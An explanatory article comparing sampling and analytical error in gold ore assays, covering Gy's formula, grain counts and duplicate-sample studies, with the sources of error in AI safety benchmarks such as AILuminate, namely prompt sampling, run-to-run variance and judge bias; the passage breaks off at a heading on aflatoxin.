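# Sampling error and analytical error in ore assays and in safety benchmarks for AI models

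## What an assay and a safety benchmark each measure

Sampling error is the difference between a sample and the whole it came from, which arises because the sample includes some parts of the whole and not others. Analytical error is the error added in measuring the sample. Mining companies face both when they estimate the gold in a body of ore from a few spoonfuls of powdered rock. Developers of AI language models also face both when they estimate how often a model gives harmful answers by testing it on thousands of prompts (the text a user types for the model to answer). In gold mining, the sampling error is usually much larger, so better laboratory instruments do little to improve the estimate. It is less clear whether this is also true of AI model evaluations.

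The theory of sampling bulk materials began with coal. A review, *The Development of the Theoretical Basis of Coal Sampling* (1955), credits L. A. Bushell with addressing the problem as a whole in 1937. Jan Visman, a Dutch mining engineer, followed with his own theory, which *Towards a Common Basis for the Sampling of Materials* (Visman, 1962) dates to 1947. His article on automatic samplers, *Het belong van automatische monsterneming; mogelijkheden en toepassingen* (Visman, 1950), separates the error from the grains of coal, the error from unevenness between parts of the lot, and the error of the analysis. The lot is the whole body of material whose average content someone wants to know, in that case the coal from one shift at a mine. Unevenness within the lot was by far the largest source of error. Pierre Gy, a French chemical engineer, built the more general Theory of Sampling between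 1950 and 1975 (Esbensen, 2018, *Pierre Gy (1924–2015)*). Gy listed eight sampling errors and traced them to the material, the equipment and how people use the equipment. He is best known for a formula that predicts the fundamental sampling error, the random error that remains even when every fragment has an equal chance of selection.

### From drill core to assay charge

A company may drill into a gold deposit to learn the grade, or average gold content, of the rock around the hole. The drill brings up a cylinder of rock called the core. *Integrating the Theory of Sampling into Underground Mine Grade Control Strategies* (Dominy, Glass and colleagues, 2018) reports that core weighs from 3 to 15 kg per metre, depending on its diameter. Geologists commonly cut the core lengthwise, keep one half for reference and send the other to a laboratory. If the core weighs 6 kg per metre, the laboratory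 receives 3 kg from each metre.

The laboratory has to reduce 3 kg of solid rock to a portion that fits in a crucible. Under Bureau Veritas Minerals' *PRP70-250* (2017), staff weigh and dry the core, crush it until more than 70% passes a 2 mm sieve, split off 250 g, and pulverise that until more than 85% passes a 75-micrometre sieve. ALS, another large laboratory company, gives the same two limits in its *Sample Preparation Quality Control* (2022), and its staff sieve at least one sample in fifty to check them. Laboratories crush the rock before splitting it because a given mass of fine material holds many more fragments than the same mass of gravel, so the result depends less on which fragments end up in the split.

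An analyst takes 30 or 50 g of the 250 g of powder as the assay charge, the only part of the rock that anyone analyses. A 50 g charge is one sixtieth of the half core. Esbensen (2014), in *The Critical Role of Sampling*, says the lot is usually between a thousand and a trillion times as large as the portion analysed.

The analysis is usually a fire assay, a method whose essentials are more than two thousand years old. ALS's *Improved Fire Assay Technology* describes the steps. The analyst mixes the charge with a flux of lead oxide, silica, borax, flour and other reagents, and melts the mixture at about 1,000 °C. Droplets of molten lead collect the gold and sink, while the rest of the rock floats above them as slag. Once the melt has cooled, the analyst removes the slag and puts the button of lead into a cupel, a porous cup of magnesia. The cupel is heated in air, at 950 °C according to Bureau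 Veritas Minerals' *FA100, FA300, FA400 & FA500* (2017). The lead oxidises and soaks into the cupel, leaving a small bead of silver, gold and other precious metals. The analyst added the silver at the start to collect the other metals. Nitric acid dissolves the silver, hydrochloric acid dissolves the gold, and an instrument measures the gold in the solution. The laboratory reports the result in grams per tonne, which equals parts per million. At 3 grams per tonne, a 50 g charge contains 0.15 milligrams of gold.

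Sampling error, in the strict sense, arises from the choice of where to drill and which half of the core to send to the laboratory. Preparation error arises while the laboratory crushes and splits the field sample down to an assay charge, and analytical error arises once the charge is in the crucible. Published tables do not always divide these stages the same way. Dominy, Purevgerel and Esbensen, for example, count the last split, from powder to charge, as part of the assay stage.

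Laboratories monitor analytical error closely. The Saskatchewan laboratory SRC loads its crucibles in trays of 24, with twenty samples, two repeats, one standard of known gold content and one blank. These checks can detect a badly calibrated instrument or a dirty crucible, but not that the core missed a rich vein a metre away. A standard also doesn't behave quite like ore, because it has to be homogeneous and therefore, as Dominy and colleagues note, contains no coarse gold.

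### From input population to failure rate

A safety benchmark is a fixed procedure for estimating how often a model gives answers it should not give. AILuminate, from the industry association MLCommons, is a convenient example because the paper *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) documents version 1.0 in detail.

An evaluation's input population is the full range of inputs it is meant to support a claim about. For AILuminate, this is roughly the single messages in American English that malicious or vulnerable users might send to a general-purpose chatbot, in twelve categories of hazard such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Because nobody can list all such messages, MLCommons paid three suppliers to write prompts and randomly drew two sets of 12,000 from the same pool. Developers may practise on one set. MLCommons keeps the other confidential and uses it for the official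 grades, with 1,000 prompts for each hazard. By design, half the prompts represent users who ask for something dangerous outright, and half represent users who know a little about safety measures and offer a pretext.

Software then sends each prompt to the model and records the answer. A run is one answer to one prompt. Language models normally generate text partly at random, so a second run of the same prompt can produce a different answer.

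A judge decides whether each answer counts as a failure. The judge can be a person, but people are slow and their verdicts are hard to repeat. MLCommons therefore combines the verdicts of a group of language models into one, and uses human ratings of a small share of answers as a check. The failure rate is the share of answers judged to be failures, so 60 failures in 12,000 answers give a rate of 0.5%. The top grade, "Excellent", allows at most 0.1%, or 12 failures in 12,000 answers.

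### Variance, standard error and bias

Repeat either procedure from the beginning, with a new core or a new list of prompts, and the result will differ. Variance measures how much. For N values x₁ to x_N with mean x̄, it is the average squared distance from the mean:

Var(x) = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Dividing it by the mean gives the relative standard deviation, a percentage that lets a geologist compare the scatter of a rich ore with that of a poor one.

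The standard error is the standard deviation of an average. For N independent random draws, it equals √(Var(x)/N), where Var(x) is the variance of a single draw. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies this formula to tests of language models. If each answer either passes or fails, and a proportion p fail, the variance is p(1 − p). So if a model fails on 5% of the 1,000 prompts for one hazard, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. Using four times as many prompts would halve the standard error.

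Bias is an error in one direction that does not shrink as more samples are taken. Visman used the term "biased sample" only for samples that contain foreign material or systematically exclude part of the lot, as when a scoop is too narrow for the large lumps. Dominy, Glass and colleagues describe a South American mine where samples grabbed from piles of broken rock gave a grade estimate that was 227% of the correct value, because the gold was mostly in the small fragments and the samples under-represented the large ones. Taking more samples the same way would not have corrected the estimate. Duplicate samples do not reveal this kind of error either, because both samples in a pair share it.

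Judges can be biased too. MLCommons tuned its judge to miss as few violating answers as possible, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that it wrongly flags many harmless ones as a result. Measured failure rates are therefore probably too high. Most AILuminate grades compare a model with a reference system scored by the same judge, which offsets much of the bias in the grade but not in the failure rate itself.

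### Why the larger error matters most

Let a result carry two random errors, e₁ from sampling and e₂ from analysis, each averaging zero. The square of the total error is e₁² + 2e₁e₂ + e₂². If the errors are independent, the middle term is positive as often as it is negative and averages out to nothing, which leaves

Var(e₁ + e₂) = Var(e₁) + Var(e₂)

The total variance is the sum of the sampling and analytical variances, so the standard deviations can't simply be added. Suppose sampling contributes a relative standard deviation of 15% and analysis one of 5%. The squares are 225 and 25, which sum to 250, so the total relative standard deviation is the square root of 250, or 15.8%. Eliminating the analytical error would reduce the total only to 15%, while halving the sampling error alone would reduce it to 9%.

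A variance share is the fraction of the total variance that one source contributes. In the example, sampling contributes 225/250, or 90%, and analysis contributes 10%, although the sampling error is only three times as large as the analytical error. A source "dominates" if it has the largest variance share.

Each source's share of the error depends on the procedure. Visman wrote the variance of sampling alone as A/W + B/N, where W is the total weight of the sample, N is the number of separate portions that make it up, and A and B are constants of the material. A heavier sample reduces only the first term. To reduce the second, the sampler has to take portions from more places in the lot. Benchmark designers have similar choices. They can add prompts, runs per prompt or judges, and each addition can change which source of error is largest.

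Adding the sampling and analytical variances also assumes that the two errors are independent, and the sum doesn't include bias. Independence is easier to defend for an assay, where error at the furnace doesn't depend on where the drill went in, than for a benchmark whose judge scores some kinds of prompt less reliably than others.

### How far the two procedures correspond

| Ore | AI model |
|---|---|
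| Lot | Input population |
| Fragment | Prompt |
| Gold content of a fragment | Chance that the model fails on a prompt |
| Assay | Judge |
| Grade, in grams per tonne | Failure rate |
| No clear counterpart | Run-to-run variance |

No published work appears to apply Gy's theory to the evaluation of AI models, so the table is an analogy that still needs testing. The statistics on its two sides are much alike, however. In *The construction of variance estimators for particulate material sampling*, Geelhoed (2010) uses "population" and "batch" as synonyms. For AI models, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as random draws from larger populations, and *CyclicJudge* (2026) divides score variance into parts due to the test scenario, the generation of the answer and the judge.

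The variation that comes from generation has no equivalent in ore. A fragment of rock contains a fixed amount of gold, so if an instrument reads the same solution twice and gives two figures, the difference is analytical error. A second fire assay isn't equivalent to running a prompt again either, because the first assay used up its charge and the second needs another 50 g of powder, with different fragments in it. A model can receive exactly the same prompt a hundred times and fail three times. Wang remarks that this kind of variation usually cannot be measured directly in the physical world. For example, a person cannot completely forget having answered a question, and a doctor cannot undo a treatment to try it again.

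Two other rows match only loosely. A drill core is a piece of the lot, whereas suppliers write a benchmark's prompts, and AILuminate contains no messages recorded from real users. Drawing prompts at random from the suppliers' pool is more like splitting crushed rock in the laboratory than like drilling. When a benchmark uses a single judge, the same tendencies affect the scoring of every answer, so part of the judge's error is bias that doesn't show up as variance.

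The questions are therefore why sampling error dominates in ore and whether the choice of prompts dominates in the same way when a model is measured. Dominy and colleagues report that field sampling accounted for 83% and 95% of the total variance in two gold deposits. Ghosh and colleagues name prompt sampling, the judge and varying responses as the main sources of uncertainty in AILuminate. From what they had observed, they thought the judge's errors were the largest source, though these were also the only errors they had quantified.

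## Theory: why small samples of ore disagree

In an ore with a grade of 1 gram per tonne, gold makes up one millionth of the weight. If that gold is in a few separate grains, a small sample may hold several of them or none, so two samples from the same well-mixed bag can give very different grades. The size of this error can be calculated from the number of grains.

### Counting grains

Suppose that all the gold in a crushed ore sits in grains of equal mass, scattered at random among fragments of barren rock. A sample contains n fragments, and each has the same small probability p of being a gold grain. The number of gold grains in the sample then has a mean of np and a variance of np(1 − p). Since p is tiny, 1 − p is practically 1, and the variance equals the mean. If λ is the expected number of grains, the standard deviation of the count is √λ, and

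relative standard deviation = √λ / λ = 1/√λ

This limiting case is the Poisson distribution. The probability of finding exactly k grains is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!, so the probability of finding none is e^(−λ).

Gold has a density of 19.3 g/cm³, so a gold sphere 0.1 mm across weighs about 10 micrograms. A 50 g assay charge at 1 gram per tonne contains 50 micrograms of gold, or about 5 such grains. The relative standard deviation of the result is therefore 1/√5, or about 45%, even if the instrument is perfect. Each grain adds 0.2 grams per tonne to the result. About one charge in eight will contain two grains or fewer and give 0.4 grams per tonne or less. About as many will contain eight or more and give at least 1.6 grams per tonne.

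Halving the diameter of the grains divides their mass by eight. The same 50 g charge then holds about 40 grains, and the error falls to 16%. Without smaller grains, the laboratory would have to analyse 400 g to get the same improvement.

### The 20-grain rule

The US Geological Survey published a rule for field work based on this arithmetic. Clifton, Hunter and colleagues (1969) showed in *Sample Size and Meaningful Gold Analysis* that the number of gold grains in a sample can determine the precision of the result. This requires that the grains have equal mass and lie at random in the deposit, that they make up less than 0.1% of all particles, that the sample contains at least 1,000 particles of all kinds, and that the analysis adds no error.

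They then asked how far the true grade could lie from the measured one. For a sample containing X grains, the 95% limits, as fractions of the measured grade, are approximately

1.92/X ± 1.96/√X

With 20 grains this gives −0.34 and +0.53 (Clifton and colleagues print the second as 0.54). If the laboratory finds 1.00 ppm, the true grade lies between 0.66 and 1.54 ppm with 95% confidence. The interval is lopsided because counts from a rich deposit vary more than counts from a poor one, so a deposit well above the measured grade could easily have produced the same sample.

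| Gold grains in the sample | Relative standard deviation | 95% limits for the true grade |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 38% | −50% to +100% |
| 20 | 22% | −34% to +54% |
| 75 | 12% | −20% to +25% |
| 400 | 5% | −9% to +10% |

Clifton and colleagues chose 20 grains because they wanted to know the grade to within roughly 50%, a target they called arbitrary. At a grade of 1 gram per tonne, meeting that target requires about 200 g of ore if the grains are spheres 0.1 mm across, and about 200 kg if they are 1 mm across.

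A field sample can meet the rule and still give a useless assay. In an example from the same paper, a geologist brings back 2 kg of material with 20 gold grains of 0.1 mg each, a grade of 1 ppm. The laboratory analyses 10 g, which is 1/200 of the sample. A portion that size holds 0.1 grains on average, so about 90% of portions (e^(−0.1)) contain no gold. A portion with one grain gives 10 ppm, ten times the true value. Even if each grain weighed a tenth as much, at the same grade, 37% of portions would contain no gold. The remedy is to grind the gold finer or to concentrate all of it from the 2 kg into the portion for analysis.

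Real gold grains also differ in size, and the coarse ones matter far more than their number suggests. If λⱼ is the expected number of grains of mass mⱼ, the relative variance becomes

Σ λⱼmⱼ² / (Σ λⱼmⱼ)²

If the same 50 g charge at 1 gram per tonne has half its gold by weight in 0.2 mm spheres and half in 0.05 mm spheres, it holds 20 grains on average. That would meet the rule if the grains were equal in size, but nearly all are small, and only about one charge in four contains a large one. The relative standard deviation is therefore 91%, compared with 22% for 20 equal grains. To account for this, Clifton and colleagues replaced the real grains with equal ones of an "effective" size, larger than the average, that would produce the same scatter.

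They tested the method on 80 pounds (36 kg) of beach sand from Oregon, which they mixed and split into portions of three sizes. The relative standard deviation was 169% for 96 portions of 10 g, 69% for 40 portions of 100 g and 23% for nine portions of 1,000 g. Each tenfold increase in mass should have divided the error by 3.2. The actual factors were 2.4 and 3.0, so the predicted scaling roughly held. Predicting the necessary sample mass from the size of the gold grains worked less well. They calculated a mass of 360 g after sieving the gold into size classes, but the scatter between portions implied 750 to 1,100 g. They could not explain the gap, though they suspected imperfect splitting and analytical error.

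### Gy's formula

The grain count works for gold that is already free of the rock. Gy wanted a formula for any broken ore, including one whose gold is still locked inside larger fragments. When the sample is a small part of the lot, the relative variance of the fundamental sampling error is

σ² = f g c l d³ / M

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| M | Mass of the sample | g |
| d | Nominal fragment size, the sieve opening that 95% of the material passes | cm |
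| f | Shape factor, the volume of a fragment divided by that of a cube of the same width (0.52 for a sphere) | none |
| g | Size-range factor, 1 if all fragments are the same size and as low as about 0.2 if sizes vary widely | none |
| c | Mineralogical factor, for low-grade gold ore practically the density of gold divided by the grade as a fraction | g/cm³ |
| l | Liberation factor, between 0 and 1 | none |

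The product f g c l d³ is in grams, so dividing it by M gives a pure number. The square root of that number is the relative standard deviation.

For gold spheres of 0.1 mm, completely free and mixed with rock fragments of the same size, f is 0.52, g and l are 1, and d³ is 10⁻⁶ cm³. A grade of 1 gram per tonne is a fraction of 10⁻⁶, so c is 19.3 million g/cm³. For a 50 g charge the formula gives σ² = 0.20 and a relative standard deviation of 45%, the same as the grain count gave. The two agree exactly because the formula here reduces to the mass of one grain (f d³ times the density of gold) divided by the mass of gold in the sample (M times the grade), which is 1/λ. Clifton and colleagues noted that their results were essentially Gy's under the same restrictions.

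### The dispute over the liberation factor

Laboratories rarely start with free grains of gold. The gold usually lies in specks within the rock, and even the richest fragments are mostly rock. The liberation factor, l, reduces the variance to allow for this. If ore is crushed to 5 mm and l is set to 1, the formula treats the gold as if it came in 5 mm nuggets, each weighing more than a gram. François-Bongarçon (2017), in *Evolution of the concept of the liberation factor*, recounts that the factor began simply as a number between 0 and 1 and later turned out to be a ratio of two variances. He finds that the proportion of liberated mineral, meaning mineral already free of the rock, approximates it well.

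Practitioners have disagreed for decades about how to estimate it. Minnitt and Assibey-Bonsu (2010), in *A comparison between the duplicate series analysis method and the heterogeneity test*, describe three approaches. One is to pick out the richest of the coarsest fragments, assay them and compare their content with the average. This works for copper, where the fragments with the most sulphide are easy to recognise, but it is very difficult for gold unless the gold clearly accompanies some visible mineral. The other two approaches use the liberation size, d_l, which is the size to which the ore has to be ground to free at least 85% of the gold. Both have the form

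l = (d_l / d)ᵇ

In the older rule, b is 0.5, so l is a square root. The newer approach, which Minnitt and Assibey-Bonsu credit to François-Bongarçon, is to find b by experiment for each ore. For most gold ores, b is close to 1.5.

The choice of b greatly affects how large a sample is needed. Consider an ore at 1 gram per tonne with a liberation size of 0.1 mm, crushed to 5 mm. Under the older rule (b = 0.5), l is 0.14, and under the newer one (b = 1.5) it is 0.0028, fifty times smaller. If f is 0.5 and g is 0.25, a relative standard deviation of 15% requires a sample of 1.9 tonnes under the older rule and 38 kg under the newer one. *The Most Common Error in Applying "Gy's Formula"* (2002) calls the older rule arbitrary, uses gold to demonstrate its absurdity, and blames it for the vast majority of misapplications of sampling theory.

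The exponent also has a physical meaning. Substituting the rule for l into Gy's formula gives

σ² = K d^α / M, where α = 3 − b

and K combines the remaining constants. If every gold grain lay alone, at random in the rock, crushing the rock without breaking the gold would not change the number of grains in a sample of given mass. The variance would not depend on d, so α would be 0 and b would be 3. In the example above, about 107 g of ore would then be enough. But gold often occurs in clusters, and a coarse fragment carries a whole cluster into the sample or leaves it out. Crushing breaks the clusters up. An α between 0 and 3 therefore describes how quickly the pieces of gold that travel together become smaller as the rock does.

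To measure α, geologists crush parts of one batch to four sizes, split each part into about 30 samples and assay them all. They plot the logarithm of σ²M against the logarithm of d. The slope of the line is α, and its intercept gives K. At the Mponeng mine in South Africa, Minnitt and Assibey-Bonsu obtained an α of 1.52 and, after scaling the variances to a grade of 1 gram per tonne, a K of 62.7. With these values, a 250 g split of ore crushed to 1 cm has a relative standard deviation of 50%. Crushing the ore to 2 mm before splitting it reduces this to 15%.

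The experiments favour the newer approach, but they do not support a single exponent for all gold. *Why the Overall Exponent in Gy's Formula Almost Never Gets Close to 2.5* (2010) argues that the α implied by the square-root rule will rarely occur. *A Version of Gy's Equation for Gold-bearing Ores* gives 1.5 as the value practitioners prefer for low-grade gold ores, but reports calibrations between 0.97 and 1.30. The experiments are imperfect because the variance they measure includes splitting errors as well as the fundamental error. Minnitt and Assibey-Bonsu used the main alternative, a test on fragments of one size, and obtained a very accurate constant that applied only to that size. The gold grains calculated from it also appeared too small compared with those seen under the microscope.

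In *The complex futility of the Liberation Factor* (2022), the sampling consultant Francis Pitard recommends dropping the factor and returning to the method that Gy's formula replaced. The geologist calculates the sample mass needed to represent the largest fragments of ore and the mass needed to represent the largest particles of gold, then uses the larger of the two. This avoids choosing b, but the geologist still has to know how large the gold particles are.

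### Why grinding gold is difficult

Gold is malleable, so in a mill its particles can flatten, fold over or smear onto other surfaces instead of shattering as brittle rock does. Banisi, Laplante and Marois (1991), in *The behaviour of gold in Hemlo Mines Ltd. grinding circuit*, ground gold flakes and silica of the same size, about 1 mm, in a laboratory to study these mechanisms separately from the mine's mill. Minnitt and Assibey-Bonsu point out that gold may break more slowly than the surrounding rock, which could leave the largest gold particles larger than the nominal fragment size.

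Laboratory sieve tests are unlikely to reveal coarse gold left in the powder. Gold makes up only a few millionths of the powder, so a batch can pass the 75-micrometre test even if all its gold is coarser than that. A single 0.2 mm gold sphere in a 50 g charge adds 1.6 grams per tonne to the result.

*A Statistical Theory for Sampling of Particulate Materials* (Lyman, 2023) reanalyses an experiment in which geologists crushed parts of the same gold ore from the Witwatersrand, the South African goldfield, to top sizes of 25, 3, 1 and 0.5 mm. From the scatter of the assays, Lyman estimated that the largest gold grains or clusters shrank from 0.60 mm to 0.09 mm, so the gold became only six or seven times finer while the rock became 50 times finer. Malleability may not explain all of this difference, since crushing rock to 3 mm can easily leave a 0.6 mm cluster whole. Lyman also inferred the gold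 sizes from assumed values of f and g rather than measuring them under a microscope. Still, someone who assumed that gold shrinks in proportion to the rock would greatly overestimate the benefit of crushing.

### Grouping and segregation

Gy derived his formula for fragments that enter the sample independently, each with the same chance of selection, but a scoop picks up neighbouring fragments together. This makes no difference in a perfectly mixed powder. However, free gold is about seven times as dense as quartz and tends to settle when someone shakes or pours the material, so one scoop may come from a rich layer and the next from a poor one. The resulting error, called the grouping and segregation error, adds to the fundamental sampling error.

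Minkkinen and Esbensen (2019), in *Sampling of particulate materials with significant spatial heterogeneity*, explain how Gy described the two kinds of heterogeneity behind these errors. Every fragment makes a contribution to the heterogeneity of the lot equal to

h = (a − a_L)/a_L × m/m̄

where a is the fragment's content, a_L is the average content of the lot, m is the fragment's mass and m̄ is the average mass of a fragment. A fragment matters more if it is heavy or if its content is far from the average. The variance of h across all fragments is the constitution heterogeneity, which remains the same however the fragments are arranged. The same calculation for groups of neighbouring fragments gives the distribution heterogeneity, which does depend on the arrangement. Gy linked the two with a grouping factor, roughly the number of fragments in one scoop, and a segregation factor for how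 strongly similar fragments lie together. A sampler can reduce the first by taking many small scoops and the second by mixing.

Slight clustering can spoil a prediction of sampling variance. Geelhoed (2009), in *Variable second-order inclusion probabilities as a tool to predict the sampling variance*, replaced Gy's assumption that particles are selected independently with a formula for pairs. If each particle has a probability q of entering the sample, the probability that two given particles both enter is q²(1 − C). C is zero for independent selection and negative for particles that tend to lie close together. When only the gold grains cluster, the relative variance is roughly 1/λ − C, where λ is the expected number of gold grains in the sample. With 100 gold grains, 1/λ is 0.01, so the variance doubles if pairs of grains enter the sample together 1% more often than they would by chance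 (C = −0.01). With 10,000 grains, an excess of 0.01% has the same effect.

Such small values of C are hard to measure. Geelhoed suggested estimating them from images of samples, but thought the method was not yet ready for routine use. In practice, geologists reduce the error by mixing and by taking many small portions, both of which shrink the B/N term in Visman's formula.

Gy's formula therefore predicts the smallest random error a sampler can expect from a given material, mass and fragment size. The prediction requires suitable material, and Minkkinen and Esbensen complain of "extensive abuse" of the formula on materials with extreme mixtures of fragment sizes, such as municipal waste. The problem is even larger in undisturbed rock, because most deposits concentrate their gold in layers, veins or pockets.

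### Skewed results

A variance describes the width of a distribution but not its shape. This hardly matters for symmetric errors, where about 95% of results lie within two standard deviations of the mean. Errors in gold assays are often far from symmetric. If a charge contains one grain on average, its relative standard deviation is 100%, and the usual 95% interval around a true grade of 1 gram per tonne would run from about −1 to 3, although a grade cannot be negative. According to the Poisson curves that Clifton and colleagues published, 37% of such charges contain no gold, 74% give the true grade or less, and 7% give more than twice the true grade. The average over many charges is correct because a few high results make up for many low ones.

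Lyman criticises Gy's theory for supplying only the variance. To obtain the whole distribution, he sorts the fragments of an ore into classes by size and gold content, and lets the number of fragments from each class vary independently according to a Poisson distribution. The assay is then approximately a weighted sum of these numbers,

A + (1/M) Σ m(a − A)N

where A is the true grade, M the expected mass of the sample, and m, a and N the fragment mass, gold content and number of fragments in each class. A computer can calculate the distribution of such a sum by working with its Fourier transform and then converting back. The variance of the result is exactly the one Gy derived, so the method extends the older theory without contradicting it. For an ore with a few large nuggets, the calculated distribution is a series of separate peaks, one for each possible number of nuggets.

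Clifton and colleagues had already calculated complete distributions for equal gold grains in 1969, and Lyman credits Johannes Venter, a South African statistician, with doing so for mixtures containing brass in 1982. Lyman's version can handle any mixture of sizes and contents, and also allows for the barren fragments.

The Witwatersrand experiment shows how the shape of the distribution changes with crushing. At a top size of 25 mm, the 30 samples of about 273 g had a mean of 12.95 grams per tonne. The lowest result was 7.5 below the mean and the highest 16.5 above it. At 0.5 mm, the extremes were 1.3 below and 1.6 above a mean of 12.41. Lyman judged that his calculated distributions agreed very well with the data. The match in width is weak evidence, because he had estimated the size of the gold from the same variances. The extreme values are a better test of the shape, but they are uncertain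 with 30 samples per size.

Skewness also affects how geologists treat outliers. Minnitt and Assibey-Bonsu removed outliers from their data before calculating the variances. Some outliers are laboratory mistakes, but others may be samples that caught a large grain by chance, which theory predicts will happen occasionally. Removing those samples makes the data look less variable and K smaller, so a sampling plan based on that K will be less precise than expected.

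### When the instrument would matter more

For free grains of equal size, the relative standard deviation is proportional to d^1.5/√M, where d is now the diameter of the gold grains. To halve the error, a laboratory can analyse four times as much powder or reduce the diameter of the gold by 37%. Finer crushing helps less where gold is still locked in clusters. With an α of 1.5, the error is proportional to the rock's fragment size to the power 0.75, so the laboratory has to crush the rock two and a half times finer to halve the error.

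These relations also let us estimate when analytical error would exceed sampling error. Minnitt and Assibey-Bonsu took the analytical error of their assays as 4%. Sampling error falls to 4% when the charge contains 625 gold grains, since 1/√625 is 0.04. For a 50 g charge to contain that many, the grains must be spheres no larger than about 0.02 mm in diameter at 1 gram per tonne, or 0.043 mm at 10 grams per tonne. If the gold is finer than this and the powder is well mixed, a better instrument would improve the result more than a larger charge. With grains of 0.1 mm at 1 gram per tonne, sampling contributes more than 99% of the combined variance.

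This comparison covers only the last step, from powder to charge. Earlier splits and the choice of where to drill add their own variance. Lyman treats variation between drill holes as a separate source and notes that it may be the largest once the handling of broken ore is well designed. Each source's share of the variance depends on the size of the gold particles, how clustered they are and the spacing of the veins in a particular deposit. These properties can't be derived from theory, so geologists measure the shares by taking duplicate samples at each stage.

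## Duplicate samples: where the error arises in gold, nuts and grain

Geologists measure how much error each stage adds by taking a second sample the same way as the first and comparing the results. They crush, split and assay the two halves of a drill core separately, so the difference between the results reflects all of those steps and the cutting of the core. Two charges from the same bag of powder differ only because of the final scoop and the assay.

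### Subtracting the later errors

If a pair gives the results x₁ and x₂, half the squared difference,

(x₁ − x₂)² / 2

estimates the variance of a single result. One pair gives a very rough estimate, so geologists average over many. With pairs from three stages, the variances are

V(field) = S + P + A

V(crushed) = P + A

V(powder) = A

where S comes from sampling in the field, P from splitting the crushed rock, and A from taking a charge of powder and analysing it. Subtracting each line from the one above it gives S and P, provided that the errors of the three stages are independent.

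The Analytical Methods Committee's *The Duplicate Method for the estimation of measurement uncertainty arising from sampling* (2009) describes a two-stage version for chemists in general. At eight or more sites, the sampler takes two samples and the laboratory analyses each twice. At one site in the committee's example, the first sample gave 377 and 382 and the second gave 576 and 514. The repeat analyses differed by 5 and 62, but the averages of the two samples, 379 and 545, differed by 166. Across all eight sites, the standard deviation was 79.5 for sampling and 33.0 for analysis, so sampling contributed 85% of the variance within a site.

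Eight pairs are a bare minimum. If the errors are normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from eight pairs has a standard error of about 25% of its own value, compared with about 2% for 1,000 pairs. The committee's later brief, *What’s novel in the new Eurachem guide on uncertainty from sampling?* (2020), recommends a cheaper design in which the laboratory repeats the analysis for only one of the two samples, which cuts the extra cost by a third.

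Geologists also have to choose at random which samples to duplicate. Stanley and Smee (2003), in *Estimation bias of mineral deposits caused by grade-based staging of multiple analyses*, simulated a laboratory that repeats only its high results. It accepts a first assay below 2 grams per tonne, adds a second if the first is between 2 and 5, adds three more if it is above 5, and reports the average. The repeat assays correct for charges that contain too much gold by chance but not for those that contain too little, so the reported grades are too low on average. With about three gold grains in each 30 g charge, the reported grades were 5% too low. With more and larger grains, they fell to about 70% of the true grade. Stanley and Smee also report large overestimates for ores with a few coarse grains, but the rule cannot produce these on average, because the added assays lower the high results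 by more than they raise any others.

### Two gold deposits

Smee and Stanley (2005), in *Sample Preparation of 'Nuggety' Samples*, applied the three-stage design to two unnamed gold deposits. One lies in igneous rock that pushed into older volcanic rock. Much of its gold is evenly spread through sulphide minerals, but some is coarser. The other consists of quartz veins with visible gold and grades of up to 1,000 grams per tonne.

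The laboratories crushed each core sample until 95% passed a 2 mm sieve, split off 1 kg, pulverised it until 95% passed 105 micrometres, and assayed 50 g of the powder, which miners call pulp. For each type of duplicate pair, Smee and Stanley fitted a line relating the standard deviation to the grade. The lines passed almost exactly through zero, so a single percentage describes the error at every grade.

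| | Igneous deposit | Vein deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Average field sample | 8 kg | 4.5 kg |
| Field pairs | 3,488 | 637 |
| Preparation pairs | 1,573 | 501 |
| Pulp pairs | 1,410 | 501 |
| Relative standard deviation, field pairs | 17.1% | 27.3% |
| Relative standard deviation, preparation pairs | 9.0% | 4.9% |
| Relative standard deviation, pulp pairs | 4.6% | 1.2% |

For the igneous deposit, the squares of the three percentages are 292.4, 81.0 and 21.2. Subtracting 81.0 from 292.4 leaves 211.4 for field sampling, which is a relative standard deviation of 14.5% and 72% of the total variance. Subtracting 21.2 from 81.0 leaves 59.8 for preparation, which is a relative standard deviation of 7.7% and 20% of the variance. The pulp stage accounts for the remaining 7%. In the vein deposit, field sampling accounts for 96.7% of the variance, preparation for 3.1% and the pulp stage for 0.2%.

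Even the pulp shares overstate the instrument's error, because the two charges in a pulp pair contain different grains of gold. The instrument's share must therefore be below 7% in the igneous deposit and below 0.2% in the vein deposit. Eliminating all the pulp error in the igneous deposit would reduce the total error only from 17.1% to 16.5%. Doubling the mass of the field samples instead would reduce it to 13.7%, if the sampling variance is inversely proportional to mass.

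Many clients asked laboratories for a different procedure, which they believed to be more precise, and Smee and Stanley wanted to test that belief. Instead of crushing a large sample and splitting off 1 kg, these laboratories pulverised everything they received, which removed the error of the split. Their machines held only 3 kg, however, so they told clients to send no more than that. A sampling error of 14.5% is what an 8 kg sample would have if it contained 47 gold grains of equal size. A 3 kg sample would contain about 18, and Smee and Stanley put its sampling error at 23.8%. With the pulp error included, the total is

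√(23.8² + 4.6²) = 24.2%

The total error therefore rises by 42%, from 17.1% to 24.2%, although the laboratory has removed a source of error. The variance doubles. (Smee and Stanley's figure of "62% more" does not match these totals and is closer to the increase in the sampling error alone.) For the vein deposit, they predicted that reducing the field sample from 4.5 kg to 3 kg would raise the total error from 27.3% to 32.9%.

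Smee and Stanley collected no 3 kg samples, so both figures for that size are calculated. The calculation also treats the gold as separate grains, which does not fit their data for the crushed rock. If 8 kg held 47 grains, 1 kg would hold about six, and splitting off 1 kg would add an error of about 41%, but the measured preparation error was only 7.7%. The 47 "grains" are probably patches of gold in the solid core that crushing breaks up and mixing spreads out. If so, the effect of a smaller core sample depends on the size and spacing of the patches. The error would very likely still grow, but the factor of 1.42 is less certain than the duplicate results.

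### Aflatoxin in nuts and figs

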